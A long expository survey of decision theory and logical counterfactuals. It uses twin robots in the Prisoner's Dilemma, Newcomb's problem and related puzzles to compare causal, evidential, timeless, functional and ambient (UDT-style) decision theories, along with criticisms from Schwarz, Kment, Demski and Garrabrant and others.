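Suppose two robots play the Prisoner's Dilemma in separate buildings and can't communicate. They run the same deterministic program, and each cares only about its own payoff. As in the earlier example, each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and if only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. As before, an agent cooperates if it can prove that both programs return the same action.

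### What a causal diagram supplies

A causal model consists of variables, arrows that run from causes to effects, and a rule for each variable. The rule gives the variable's value, or the probabilities of its values, based on the variables with arrows into it. A diagram of the two robots might have variables for the shared source code, each robot's action, and the first robot's payoff. Arrows would run from the source code to both actions and from both actions to the payoff.

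Judea Pearl, who developed this kind of model, defined an operation called an intervention, written do(X = x). It sets the variable X to x, removes the arrows into X, and recalculates everything downstream. All other variables keep their probabilities. Removing the arrows separates the effects of X from what X merely indicates. For example, a low barometer reading is evidence that a storm is coming, but pushing the needle down by hand doesn't make a storm more likely.

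Causal decision theory evaluates an action by intervening on it. Suppose the first robot thinks the second will cooperate with probability p. Intervening on the first robot's action removes the arrow from the source code to that action, so p stays the same. Cooperating then has an expected payoff of 3p, and defecting has an expected payoff of 5p + (1 − p) = 1 + 4p. Defecting is better by 1 + p, whatever p is. Both robots reason this way, so both defect and get 1.

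This verdict depends on the diagram. *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) defines counterfactual dependence relative to a causal model and the actual values of its variables. Two people who draw different diagrams of the robots can therefore disagree about what depends on what, even if both apply the definition correctly.

### A variable for the computation

Timeless decision theory adds a variable for the output of the program that both robots run, with an arrow to each robot's action. The first robot intervenes on this variable instead of on its own action. If it sets the output to "cooperate", both robots cooperate and it gets 3. If it sets the output to "defect", both defect and it gets 1. It therefore cooperates, even though no signal passes between the buildings.

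MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, trace the disagreement to two ways of understanding an intervention on a robot's policy. The intervention could change what the source code produces on one machine. Only that robot's action would then change, and the shared code would explain why the two robots normally act alike. This reading fits Pearl's own notion of causality, which is physical. Alternatively, the intervention could change what the source code produces wherever it runs, which would also change the other robot's policy. MacDermott et al. call a diagram based on this second reading a "logical-causal" model.

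Evidential decision theory recommends cooperating under either of these diagrams, because it rates an action by what an agent would expect on learning that it had taken that action. If the first robot learned that it had cooperated, it would expect the second to have cooperated as well.

Timeless decision theory requires someone to decide where the arrows from the computation go. This is easy for two identical programs. But if the second robot ran different code, like Nesov's `agent2()`, someone could miss the arrow to it, and the first robot would then defect.

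Nesov wrote that Yudkowsky's idea had led to the question of how to find the right dependencies to put in the problem statement. He credits Wei Dai with the first scheme that infers them automatically, and sees this as the advance over timeless decision theory. An ambient agent uses the definitions of `agent()` and `world()`, rather than a diagram, to prove that cooperating implies 3 and defecting implies 1. These implications replace both the arrows and the intervention of a causal model. According to Nesov, it is enough to define the utility of the actual environment, so nobody has to specify what the world would be like if the agent acted differently, or how much that would be worth.

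The agent still needs a complete description of the world. For the robots, `world()` has to include both programs, the rules of the game and the payoffs. It leaves out only which of these things depend on the agent's decision. This description can require more detail than a causal diagram, which can represent the second robot with one variable and a table of probabilities. The agent needs the code of both programs to prove that they agree, whereas someone drawing a diagram can omit the code but has to know already how the robots' actions are related.

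### Changing a body or changing a result

A reader of *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, posting as torekp, thought ordinary physics was enough to explain what an agent could do. A physical counterfactual is a claim about what would happen if the physical state of the world were changed at one point. Torekp said such claims follow trivially from physical laws. For example, the ideal gas law implies that doubling the temperature of a gas at constant volume would double its pressure, whether or not anyone ever heats it. So determinism supports counterfactuals. Torekp added that an agent could take an action if nothing but its own rationality prevents it, meaning that the agent would have taken the action if it had been the best one.

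Slepnev replied that torekp was treating as trivial many things he had set out to demystify. Another reader, Benja, tried to explain where the two differed. Suppose a function `step(state)` takes the state of the world and returns its state a moment later. To evaluate an action, one could take the state at the time of the decision, replace the agent with a version that has decided on that action, and run the world forward with `step`. Benja had once thought that real decision-making approximated this procedure.

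When the second robot is a copy of the first, the procedure still replaces only the first, so the second does the same thing in every altered state. Defecting then gives the first robot a better outcome whatever the second does. Benja concluded that physical counterfactuals don't give an acceptable decision theory. An acceptable theory needs logical counterfactuals, which are claims about what would be the case if a fixed computation had a different result. Benja granted that it isn't obvious what such a claim means, and took Slepnev's post as an answer.

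Replacing one robot is equivalent to intervening on its action. Replacing both requires first working out that their decisions are linked, which is what an ambient agent has to prove. Benja's argument also assumes that defecting against a copy is a mistake. Someone who accepts causal decision theory would say the procedure gives the right answer.

Torekp agreed that physical counterfactuals were the issue, and wanted logical counterfactuals to supplement them, not replace them. When Slepnev asked for a reason other than intuition, torekp pointed to human choosers. A person has no access to her source code, so she can suppose that she does A and then that she does B without contradicting herself. She may reasonably believe that A would turn out better even if she can't prove it. Even if she knew the physical laws, she would lack the starting conditions and the time to calculate. She still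 has to know what physical effects her actions would have, and torekp counted this as knowledge even though she doesn't deduce it.

This is a good objection to proof search as a general account of choice, though it doesn't determine what the robots should do. Slepnev's agent can't use a well-supported but unproven belief. The objection to logical dependence is weaker, since a person can have good but inconclusive evidence that someone else reasons as she does.

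### Causal decision theory without a diagram

If a world consists only of code, it isn't clear what causal decision theory would recommend, since there are no arrows to cut. *Difference between CDT and ADT/UDT as constant programs*, posted on LessWrong on 19 March 2012, proposed an answer. It divides an agent into three modules:

- The Simulator runs a function for a limited number of steps and reports the result if the function finishes.
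- The Correlator compares the source code of two functions and looks for a short proof that they return the same value.
- The Executive divides computing time between the other two, collects moral arguments, and returns the best action found.

In this proposal, a causal agent has a Simulator but no Correlator. It can't simulate itself, because the simulation would never finish, so it can't even prove that its own output equals its own output. The post claims that it therefore defects against itself. An agent with a working Correlator can prove that the two outputs are equal, and cooperates.

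When a commenter asked for details, the poster described a simpler causal agent. It runs the world program and treats any function that takes too long as an unknown number. It assigns probabilities to all the unknowns except its own output, and picks the output with the highest expected utility. For the robots, the expected utility is 3p for cooperating and 1 + 4p for defecting, the same as in the causal diagram.

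The commenter objected that in the symmetric Prisoner's Dilemma the world program makes two identical calls to the agent, and asked whether the agent would pick one of them at random as "myself". The poster answered that when the calls are identical, even a causal agent knows that it influences both, so it cooperates. Modeling the dilemma properly requires giving the second player a function with a different name but the same source code.

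The commenter accepted this answer and called it a nice way of looking at the theory. But the answer makes the decision depend on whether a programmer used one name or two, which is not a fact about the robots. A causal diagram avoids this problem by having one variable for each robot's action. The answer is also hard to reconcile with the post's claim that a causal agent can't prove that its output equals itself.

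The poster also suggested that an agent could recognize every correlation by running code and comparing source texts. The commenter gave a counterexample in which `f()` and `g()` both take too long to run. The sums `f()+g()` and `g()+f()` are still equal, but the agent can't tell without knowing that the order of addition doesn't matter. The poster derived that law from a program for addition, then conceded that using it would mean applying the method to arbitrary code, not just code in the world program. A Correlator that could do this would be close to a general theorem prover, which is what Slepnev's agent started with.

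### Functional decision theory

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) again uses diagrams and interventions. The agent treats its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and asks which output would be best. Two physical systems that compute the same function "subjunctively depend" on it, as Nesov's ten calculators depend on the sum they all compute.

Yudkowsky and Soares regard causal dependence as a special case. For example, if a scribe writes down what a calculator in Paris displays, a different result would have led to a different note. But correlation alone isn't enough for dependence. If the calculator in Paris and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one for Paris would not change the color of the one in Tokyo.

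The agent has a probability distribution P, a graph G that represents what depends on what, and an observation x. If V is the value of the outcome, the rule is:

FDT(P, G, x) = the action a that maximizes E[V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)]

Here E is the expected value, and the FDT inside the brackets is a variable in the agent's model for the output of its own decision procedure. Causal decision theory has a similar formula, but it intervenes on the physical action and updates its probabilities on what the agent has seen. In the robot example, the other robot's action depends on the FDT variable, so the agent compares 3 with 1 and cooperates.

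Functional decision theory can handle probabilities, which Slepnev's algorithm can't use directly. If the predictor in Newcomb's problem is right 99% of the time, taking one box has an expected value of 990,000. Taking both has an expected value of 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,001,000 = 11,000, so the agent takes one box.

It also differs from evidential decision theory. In the smoking lesion problem, a lesion causes both cancer and a desire to smoke, while smoking itself is harmless. An evidential agent that enjoys smoking still abstains, because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion. Yudkowsky and Soares say that their agent smokes, because the lesion doesn't compute or predict its decision.

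This depends on having the right graph. The paper first considers a "true" operator, which would update the agent's probabilities to represent a scenario where a given logical sentence is true. With it one could ask, for instance, how likely the Riemann hypothesis would be if the twin prime conjecture were false. Yudkowsky and Soares say it isn't clear how to define this operator, so they require the graph as an input.

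Pearl explained how to learn the arrows of a causal graph from observation and experiment, but nobody has found a similar method for other kinds of subjunctive dependence. Yudkowsky and Soares call finding such a method perhaps the largest open problem in the study of their theory, and they aren't sure that Pearl's framework can solve it.

Another option is for the agent to ask what would happen if it used a different decision function, which is at least possible. But a predictor predicts the function the agent actually uses. For the prediction to match the action, the agent would have to imagine its actual function behaving like the other one, which is again impossible.

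They consider the difficulty technical, not philosophical. Mathematicians reason comfortably about unproved conjectures, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably contradictory. The agent also needs answers only to narrow questions, such as how a predictor would respond if the agent's output were different. But mathematicians usually reason this way while they don't know whether the conjecture is true, whereas an agent may still have to suppose that its function returns "defect" when it is almost certain that the function returns "cooperate".

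An input graph is a step backward by Nesov's standard because it consists of explicit dependencies. His own method replaces the graph only where the agent can find proofs, so it does not help an agent that has only good evidence that another player reasons as it does.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), a paper about agents that learn alongside each other, also supplies the dependence as an input. Classical game theory assumes that the other players' policies stay fixed when one player changes its behavior. The paper notes that this can be wrong for agents whose policies are functionally related, so it adds a "dependency distribution" that specifies how likely each allowable universe is. The agents use this distribution to evaluate changes in their behavior. For the two robots, it could rule out every universe in which they act differently, but someone would still have to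 specify that.

### Schwarz's objections

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz writes that there are no good models for supposing something mathematically impossible. When mathematicians suppose that there is a largest prime, they accept whatever follows, including a contradiction. If the agent's supposition works the same way, anything at all would be the case if its function returned a different output. In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes would leave the second box empty, but the box would also contain a million dollars, or a round square.

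The agent's probabilities cause a related problem. Presumably the agent remains certain of the axioms of arithmetic while it supposes that its function returns "defect". If the function in fact returns "cooperate", those axioms imply that the supposition is false. The agent is then certain of the axioms but not of what follows from them, which violates the laws of probability. Ambient control avoids this problem because its agent uses proofs of limited length instead of probabilities, and doesn't reach a proof that the supposition is false.

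Schwarz asks why the agent should suppose anything impossible. It could suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in this problem", which is possible because some agents do choose A. Yudkowsky and Soares instead hold fixed that the agent follows their theory. Schwarz guesses that they have a reason but says they don't give it.

Schwarz also thinks the supposition changes too much. In his example, a man is deciding whether to have children, which would make his life miserable. His father probably faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory recommended against having children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. The theory therefore recommends that he have children. Schwarz points out that an agent who follows causal decision theory would have a much better life in this situation.

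Schwarz thinks that defecting is the rational choice for the twin robots. He grants that twins who both cooperate do better, but says one can get this result by changing what they care about. Suppose each robot valued the other's payoff as much as its own. Mutual cooperation would then be worth 6 to each, mutual defection 2, and the mixed outcomes 5. Cooperating would be better whatever the other robot did, so even a causal agent would cooperate. This is a sensible way to build cooperative robots, but it changes the problem, which is about what selfish robots should do.

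*When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) also defends defection, but for players who aren't copies. Its two players, Alice and Sue, each know little about how the other decides and are certain they will never face the situation again. The paper argues that causal decision theory gives the right advice in this case. An ambient agent would have trouble disagreeing, because it couldn't prove any link between its action and that of a stranger whose reasoning it doesn't know.

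### Kment's account of determined choices

In *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, Kment keeps the causal theorist's idea that some facts are beyond the agent's influence, but disagrees about what follows when those facts determine the choice. In one of his examples, which comes from Arif Ahmed, you are certain that determinism is true, and you can raise your arm or keep it down. P is the claim that yesterday's state of the universe and the laws of nature together guarantee that you keep it down.

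| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise your arm | Win $10 | Lose $1 |
| Keep it down | Win $1 | Lose $10 |

You can't affect the past or the laws, so the usual causal reasoning treats P as fixed. Raising your arm is then $9 better whether P is true or false. But P must be false if you raise your arm, so you lose $1, whereas P must be true if you keep it down, so you win $1. Ahmed and Kment agree that you should keep it down.

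On Kment's account, you should hold fixed all the facts your decision doesn't causally affect, and evaluate each option on the assumption that it is compatible with those facts. This leads to the same choices as evidential decision theory if you are certain that those facts determine your action, and the same choices as causal decision theory if you are certain that they don't. If you are unsure, you take a weighted average.

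Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem is 99% reliable, and you think the second box is as likely to be full as empty. If you are certain that earlier facts determine your choice, Kment's rule gives 990,000 for one box and 11,000 for both. If you are certain that they don't, it gives 500,000 for one box and 501,000 for both, even if you think earlier facts give one of the actions a 99.99% chance. Kment admits that such a sudden change can seem implausible, but replies that becoming certain of determinism also suddenly changes the probability you should give to the box being full, given that a particular choice is compatible with the past.

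He doesn't discuss copies, but his rule seems to recommend cooperation between robots that are certain earlier facts determine their actions. If cooperating is compatible with those facts, the shared program must return "cooperate", so the other robot cooperates too. The same reasoning applies to defecting, so each robot compares a payoff of 3 for cooperating with 1 for defecting. The rule gives this answer without a variable for the computation and without supposing that a function returns something it doesn't.

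However, this works only for an agent that doesn't know all of the earlier facts. As far as a person knows, the past is compatible with either choice. Slepnev's agent knows its complete source code, which is compatible with only one of its actions. It doesn't know which one, but only because it hasn't worked out what the code returns. Kment represents an agent's uncertainty by probabilities over possible worlds, and there is no possible world in which the same code returns something else.

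## Does the model presuppose the counterfactuals it claims to explain?

Code that returns 2 does so in every possible world, so a claim about what would happen if it returned 1 can't describe a possible world where it returns 1. Nesov thinks a problem statement can leave out counterfactual worlds and their utilities, because these worlds are implicit in the definition of the actual world. In Newcomb's problem, for instance, the "value" of taking both boxes is just the 1,000 in the theorem the agent proves about that action. Nesov wrote that this suggests a reduction of counterfactual worlds, meaning an explanation that doesn't presuppose them.

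In *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, Slepnev claims to explain only counterfactuals about the agent itself, such as what its untaken actions would lead to. He hoped that similar results might someday make separate theories of counterfactual reasoning unnecessary. One reader had thought of the problem as ordinary decision theory applied to a choice among possible versions of `agent()`. He then realized that ordinary decision theory assumes a notion of "could", while Slepnev's algorithm produces one.

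Both claims fail if the method implicitly depends on a prior idea of what would have happened. That idea could enter through the theorems the agent uses or the reasons for trusting them.

### The theorem about the untaken action

Suppose the agent proves "`agent()==1` implies `world()==5`" and "`agent()==2` implies `world()==1000`", and so returns 2. If its theory is sound, `world()` returns 1000. A reader pointed out that no similar argument shows that `world()` would have returned 5 if the agent had returned 1. Because the agent returns 2, the first theorem is vacuously true, and so is the same statement with any other number in place of 5. He thought the counterfactual had no clear meaning beyond the fact that the agent's search finds this theorem.

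The reader didn't consider this a flaw in the algorithm. The agent acts on the theorem about the action it takes, which has a true premise, and the other theorem only has to rank lower in the comparison. He doubted that anyone could construct a world in which the algorithm intuitively fails to optimize, unless the world is so complicated that the proofs get too long.

This defends the agent's choice, but not the explanation of counterfactuals. If "returning 1 would have yielded 5" means only that a search finds a certain theorem, it describes the search, and a different search could make a different counterfactual true. Nesov might accept this, since he calls the value of counterfactuals an artifact of the agent's moral arguments. But people who say "I would have got 5" usually think they could be wrong about it, no matter how carefully they reasoned.

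Philosophers call a counterfactual with an impossible premise a counterpossible. According to Jenny's *Counterpossibles in Science* (2018), the orthodox view is that all counterpossibles are true, which would make them uninformative. Jenny challenges this view with examples from the theory of computation. No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary statement of first-order logic is valid, meaning true under every interpretation. If there were such an algorithm, there would also be one for deciding whether an arbitrary program halts, because we can translate any program into a statement that is valid exactly when the program halts. Jenny counts this counterpossible as true. But he rejects the claim that an algorithm for validity would also give us one for deciding which statements of arithmetic are true, which is a much harder problem.

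If Jenny is right, a counterpossible, meaning a counterfactual with an impossible premise, can be false. His examples work because computability theory defines exactly what a program could compute if it had the answers to some unsolvable problem. Nesov and Slepnev need an equally exact account of what would follow from actions the agent doesn't take, and they propose proof in the agent's theory.

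### True statements that recommend the wrong action

The reader who raised the vacuity problem also considered an agent that uses probabilities instead of proofs. The agent calls a function, `probability()`, that estimates how likely a logical statement is to be true. For each action, it uses this function to estimate the probability that the action implies each possible utility, then computes the action's expected utility from these probabilities. The reader had once hoped to judge such functions by their accuracy: a good one would assign little probability to false statements.

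His counterexample uses the earlier world that returns 1000 for action 1 and 5 for any other action, where two true statements led an agent to the worse action. A misleading function gives 99% to each of those statements, "`agent()==1` implies `world()==1`" and "`agent()==2` implies `world()==5`". Suppose it puts the remaining 1% for each action on a utility of 0. Action 1 then has an expected utility of 0.99 and action 2 has 4.95, so the agent returns 2 and gets 5. (The remaining 1% matters. If the function had put it on 1000 for action 1, that action would have scored 10.99 and the agent would have chosen well.)

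As before, the agent's choice makes both statements true. A more helpful function would give 99% to "`agent()==1` implies `world()==1000`". The agent would then return 1, making that statement true as well. Each function looks accurate in the situation it brings about, although one leads to 5 and the other to 1000.

The reader also wrongly assumed that different utilities for the same action exclude each other, so that their probabilities sum to at most 1. If the agent is 99% sure that it won't return 1, it should be at least 99% sure of "`agent()==1` implies `world()==U`" for every U, because the implication is true whenever the agent doesn't return 1. With ten possible utilities, the probabilities would sum to at least 9.9.

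Slepnev concluded that a function of this kind can be completely truthful and still evil, because a true statement needn't be provable. The theory can prove "`agent()==1` implies `world()==1000`" from the code of `world()`. If it also proved "`agent()==1` implies `world()==1`", it would prove that the agent doesn't return 1, which the diagonal rule prevents a sound theory from doing. So the second, misleading statement can be true, but a sound theory can't prove it.

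The function `probability()` is close to the "mathematical intuition" module in Wei Dai's theory. Wei Dai explained the module to a participant, who came to think that it couldn't work. Proving that it works would require assuming that it behaves far better than actual mathematical intuition does.

### Silly and serious counterfactuals

Provability alone doesn't separate good counterfactuals from bad ones. If a program returns 2, Peano arithmetic can prove that it does, and can then prove that returning 1 implies any statement. Slepnev's example in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* is that a different choice would have caused Santa to appear. He called such statements "silly" counterfactuals, as opposed to "serious" ones such as the two Newcomb implications, and admitted that he couldn't say exactly how the two kinds differed.

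His 2010 agent avoids silly counterfactuals only because its proof limit stops it from proving what it will do and using that proof to derive an absurd consequence. A critic could say that this relies on an unstated standard, namely that good counterfactuals have a short proof that doesn't depend on what the agent actually does. If people accept that standard only because it gives the answers they already expected, the method presupposes what it is supposed to explain.

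One reader tried to make the standard explicit by proposing that "P implies Q" is silly if the easiest way to prove it is to prove that P is false or that Q is true. The Santa counterfactual fails this test, because one proves it by proving that the agent won't make the other choice. Slepnev replied that he could alter the formal system to make some proofs longer than others, and that an agent relying on the test would then fall into traps like those Löb's theorem creates. Any proof that the agent behaves well would have to depend on the exact order in which the agent considers proofs, and nobody knew how to reason formally about that.

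The same reader suggested that a counterfactual is serious if one can prove it without knowing anything about the agent's code. The Newcomb implications pass this test because they follow from the code of `world()` alone. But Slepnev pointed out that the agent doesn't receive the world already divided into itself and everything else. In `world2()`, for instance, the agent has to study its own code to prove that the predictor agrees with it, so the implications it needs would fail the test. The reader had already guessed that the condition wasn't necessary.

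Slepnev's own solution was the oracle agent with the diagonal rule. If the agent's theory is sound, the rule prevents the theory from proving silly counterfactuals, and the agent takes whatever action the theory proves to be best, if there is one. This definition of the best action mentions neither proof length nor counterfactuals, so it is a good answer to the charge of a hidden standard. But it makes the best action depend on a formal theory, and a theory can prove implications that seem wrong.

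*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* responds to a conjecture by Scott Garrabrant. He conjectured, roughly, that if "P implies Q" is much easier to prove than "P implies not Q", then Q would be the case if P were. In the counterexample, the world returns 5 if the agent returns 2. If the agent returns 1, the world returns 10 if Peano arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it isn't. The agent returns 1 if Peano arithmetic proves "`agent()==1` implies `world()==10`", and otherwise returns 2.

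Peano arithmetic is consistent, as almost all mathematicians believe, so one would expect action 1 to yield 10. But Peano arithmetic proves that it yields 0:

1. Suppose that the agent returns 1 and the world doesn't return 0. Then Peano arithmetic is consistent, since otherwise the world would return 0.
2. The agent returns 1 only if its search succeeds. So Peano arithmetic proves "`agent()==1` implies `world()==10`".
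3. Peano arithmetic can also verify that the search succeeds. It therefore proves that the agent returns 1, and hence that the world returns 10.
4. So Peano arithmetic proves what step 1 supposes. Since Peano arithmetic is consistent, it stays consistent when one adds this supposition as an axiom.
5. Peano arithmetic with the added axiom has now proved its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, only an inconsistent theory can do that, so the supposition contradicts Peano arithmetic. This proves "`agent()==1` implies `world()==0`".

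If Peano arithmetic is sound, the agent finds no proof that action 1 yields 10, so it returns 2 and gets 5. In a version with a proof limit, the proof that action 1 yields 0 is short, while any proof that it yields 10 is longer than the limit. A preference for short proofs therefore selects the wrong counterfactual.

*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* traces the mistake to step 2, which infers that the search succeeded from the action that its success would have caused. The inference is logically valid, but it runs from effect to cause, and an intervention in a causal model would cut that link. Arguably, the guarantee for Slepnev's agents never covered this world, because Peano arithmetic can't prove the correct implication for action 1. But we already need some idea of what action 1 would yield to call that implication correct.

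### The same result, written differently

A reader of Slepnev's 2010 post worried that an agent's alternatives depend on how someone writes the world program. Two programs might return the same result as each other whatever `agent()` returned, but an agent with finite resources might prove things about one that it can't prove about the other. Nesov accepted that the definition matters.

Some dependence of this kind is necessary, because the agent can influence a world that computes 10 from the agent's decision but not one whose only line is `return 10`.

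It is harder to defend treating two worlds differently when they respond to actions in the same way. Yet a long, pointless calculation can push a proof past the agent's length limit without changing what any action yields.

Slepnev's oracle agent can handle this case. If its theory proves that two world programs return the same result, it proves the same implications about both, so the agent can in effect treat them as the same program. It won't mistake the world that pays 5 or 10 for `return 10`, because a proof that the two return the same result would also prove that the agent returns 2. However, harmless changes to the code can still affect an agent with a proof limit.

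Nesov's move from programs to axioms left some of this arbitrariness in place. The reader was pleased that the world no longer had to be a program, but noted that one still had to choose among many deductive systems. Nesov said he wouldn't settle that choice. The choice also affects the alternatives, because a theory that assumes the consistency of Peano arithmetic can prove what some Peano arithmetic agents return, and can then derive absurd consequences from their other actions. This dependence on the deductive system seems acceptable in an account of how an agent deliberates, since agents who know different things may consider different consequences, but it is much less acceptable in an account of what would really have happened.

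### Weakening the standard of proof

Nesov had suggested that an agent without suitable proofs could rely on an unproved assumption X. The agent would weight each utility by the inverse of X's length, so that an assumption of 10 symbols counts ten times as much as one of 100, and then add up the weighted utilities for each action. Nesov noted that the algorithm looked potentially dangerous.

These weights make Slepnev's objection, that X could simply be "false", so damaging. "False" is about as short as an assumption can be, and from it the agent can prove that any action yields a billion, or any larger number. These statements get a very large weight, so the agent learns nothing about its actions from the totals.

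Banning the word "false" wouldn't be enough, because a contradiction can take many forms and no general method recognizes them all. Even a true assumption can cause the problem. Let X be "`agent()` does not return 1". If the agent returns 2, X is true. But X contradicts `agent()==1`, so the two together imply a utility of a billion. To exclude this X, the agent would have to know which truths it may keep while it supposes that it returns 1. The philosopher Nelson Goodman described the same difficulty for ordinary counterfactuals in 1947. He called the truths one may keep "cotenable" with the premise, and found that he could explain cotenability only with another counterfactual.

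Commenters on *What a reduction of “could” could look like* proposed several repairs. One mentioned relevant and paraconsistent logics, in which a contradiction doesn't imply everything. Another wanted to take the assumptions from the world itself. In his example, `fact()` returns 1 if some fact holds and 0 otherwise, and the agent works out what each action yields in either case. If the agent can't compute `fact()`, it needs a probability for each case. This approach prevents the agent from choosing "false" as an assumption, but someone has to decide which parts of the program count as facts and how likely they are.

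### Adding random errors

Untaken actions would also remain possible if the agent sometimes made mistakes. A reader of *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* proposed assuming, only for the purposes of proof, that every instance of the agent has a small chance of being a different program that acts at random. Each action would then have a positive probability, so the agent could work out what to expect given that action without assuming anything impossible.

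Slepnev asked whether errors in different instances of the agent occur together. In Newcomb's problem, one instance produces the prediction and another produces the action. Suppose each returns the wrong action 1% of the time.

| | Expected value of one box | Expected value of both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Separate errors, agent normally takes one box | 990,000 | 991,000 |
| Separate errors, agent normally takes both boxes | 10,000 | 11,000 |
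| One shared error | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |

If the errors are separate, an error in the action does not affect the prediction. Taking both boxes is then better by 1,000 whatever the agent normally does, as in causal decision theory. If both instances always err together, the prediction changes with the action and the agent takes one box. Slepnev agreed that a shared error would solve Newcomb's problem, but he considered the assumption too strong and had already called it unrealistic for games like the Prisoner's Dilemma.

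To specify a shared error, someone has to say which parts of the world are instances of the agent, but an ambient agent is supposed to discover this itself when a predictor's code is unfamiliar. The reader replied that one can define the probabilities however one likes, since nobody has to build the erring agents, and that one might identify agents as whatever isn't immediately predictable. Slepnev wanted something more exact. He said he was trying to define optimization mathematically and was not yet trying to build a good optimizer.

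Nesov encountered the same obstacle in a different way. He at first thought that the diagonal rule had solved a long-standing problem, because it forces the agent's theory to produce a consistent account of the consequences of every action. He then noticed that one can get much the same result by removing the agent from the world and inserting an equivalent program that the theory can't understand. But this replacement requires first finding every instance of the agent, and doing that already solves the problem.

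### The problem as later work states it

In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) survey the obstacles to a theory of agents that are part of their own environment. Under most theories of choice, an agent should pick the action a that maximizes some function f(a). An agent inside its environment has no such function. They list logical counterfactuals among the major open problems, and ask how an agent should reason about taking action B if it can prove that it will take action A.

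Probability theory doesn't answer this question. The probability of outcome O given action B is P(O and B) divided by P(B). If the agent is certain that it won't take B, P(O and B) and P(B) are both 0 and the fraction is undefined.

People often suggest that a real agent is never quite certain of its action, because its hardware might fail. Demski and Garrabrant reply that this uncertainty makes the counterfactuals well defined but doesn't make them reasonable. In their example, an agent is confident that it almost always takes the left path. It would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, in which case it would be insane, with many other bad consequences. It therefore expects going right to be terrible, and goes left. An agent that always goes left for this reason is reasoning badly, because its belief about the right path has nothing to do with the path itself.

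An agent could instead take every action now and then, at moments it can't predict, and learn from the results. But an unpredictable action may have different results from a regular one. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an applicant for a security guard job whose interviewer can read the applicant's source code. A rare random theft might go well, because the interviewer may be unable to predict it or may not think a one-off theft worth punishing. An applicant who learned from this that stealing has good results, and made it a policy, wouldn't get the job.

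Someone looking at a decision problem from outside can easily evaluate these counterfactuals. Slepnev relied on this when he said that we can replace `agent()` with other programs and compare what `world()` returns. For Demski and Garrabrant, anyone who can plug in different agents has already divided the universe into an agent and a world with a hole for the agent, which they call most of the work. The agent can't observe that division from inside.

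They seriously consider the possibility that there are no correct counterfactuals, and that the way we set up decision problems may be misleading. But they think there would still be something to explain, because intelligent agents clearly do something in order to choose. A person who knows that she will take 10 dollars rather than 5 might believe something absurd about taking the 5, such as that she would have to be blind to do it. This does no harm, because she still takes the 10. A formal agent can instead know that it will take the 5 and have absurd beliefs about taking the 10.

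Members of the forum have also argued about whether every account of counterfactuals is circular. One side suspects so, because counterfactuals are so common in reasoning that even a careful explanation is likely to use some. In one exchange, a participant said that one could study the mental machinery behind counterfactual thinking like any other mechanism, then realized that his opponent was asking how a reasoner with that machinery reaches correct conclusions. Ambient control explains the mechanism much better than it explains why the conclusions are correct. One can describe its proof search completely without mentioning what would have happened, but the claim that the search picks the best action compares the agent's choice with what other actions would yield.

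### Attempts since then

Demski took up the question again in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, which describes an "inferential" theory that an agent should reason about an action as it would about new information. In logic, this means adding the action as an axiom and seeing what follows, which is essentially what an ambient agent does. Demski thinks the theory is probably wrong because it fails on a problem in which a troll blows up a bridge if the agent crosses without expecting to benefit. The agent has to believe that crossing is bad if it can prove so, and this requirement lets Löb's theorem produce the proof.

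On the rival "subjective" theory, rational counterfactuals only have to satisfy certain constraints. There is no correct procedure for finding them, just as the laws of probability don't determine which beliefs to start from. The basic constraint is that if an agent believes A would be true if B were, and B is true, then A must be true too. Ambient control meets this constraint when the theorem the agent acts on is true, which was the original reply to the vacuity objection. But the constraint is weak enough that, as Demski notes, a theory with little else in it would allow a rational agent to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

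Demski rejects that permissive theory as well. He argues that if an agent's counterfactual expectations differ from what it would expect on learning that it had taken the action, someone can offer it a set of bets on which it is sure to lose. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* proposes a compromise in which the two expectations agree in reality but may differ inside a hypothetical argument. Suppose that crossing the bridge safely is worth 10, an explosion is worth −10 and staying put is worth 0, and that the agent's counterfactual value for crossing is 10. Inside a hypothetical argument where the agent has proved that crossing leads to the explosion, that value can remain 10. The proof would then no longer stop the agent from crossing, so Löb's theorem doesn't apply. Demski had not yet constructed a theory with this property.

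A more recent proposal, *Operationalizing FDT*, returns to causal diagrams and tries to define their arrows for logical facts. Its main example is Parfit's hitchhiker, in which a driver offers to take a stranded man to town only if she predicts that he will pay her on arrival. Once the man can see that he is in town, refusing to pay seems to have no downside. Under the proposal, he forgets every fact that depends on his decision, including the fact that he is in town, before he considers what each decision would lead to. He then concludes that if he wouldn't pay, he would still be stranded, so he pays.

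The agent infers which facts depend on which from their correlations, as one does with ordinary causal diagrams. This requires a state of knowledge in which it doesn't yet know the facts, so it has to return to an earlier state or construct one. The agent could instead count two facts as related if a proof of one makes the other easier to prove. This would work even for facts it already knows, but nobody has checked that the resulting arrows in the diagram match people's intuitions. *Operationalizing FDT* also concedes that one step of its procedure appeals to intuition, and that a proper formalization would have to eliminate this step.

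None of these proposals settles how much of the world should change along with the agent's decision. *How counterfactual are logical counterfactuals* discusses what a robot in the Prisoner's Dilemma should imagine when it supposes that it defects. Its exact clones presumably defect too. Perhaps every agent with the same decision theory also defects, or perhaps early humans betrayed one another and died out, leaving no people. Demski and Garrabrant mention the idea that an agent fully controls its exact copies and has much less control over agents that merely resemble it, but they don't know how this would work. Ambient control counts only the consequences that the agent can prove from its own output. This covers the clones but gives the agent no guidance about an opponent who thinks roughly as it does.
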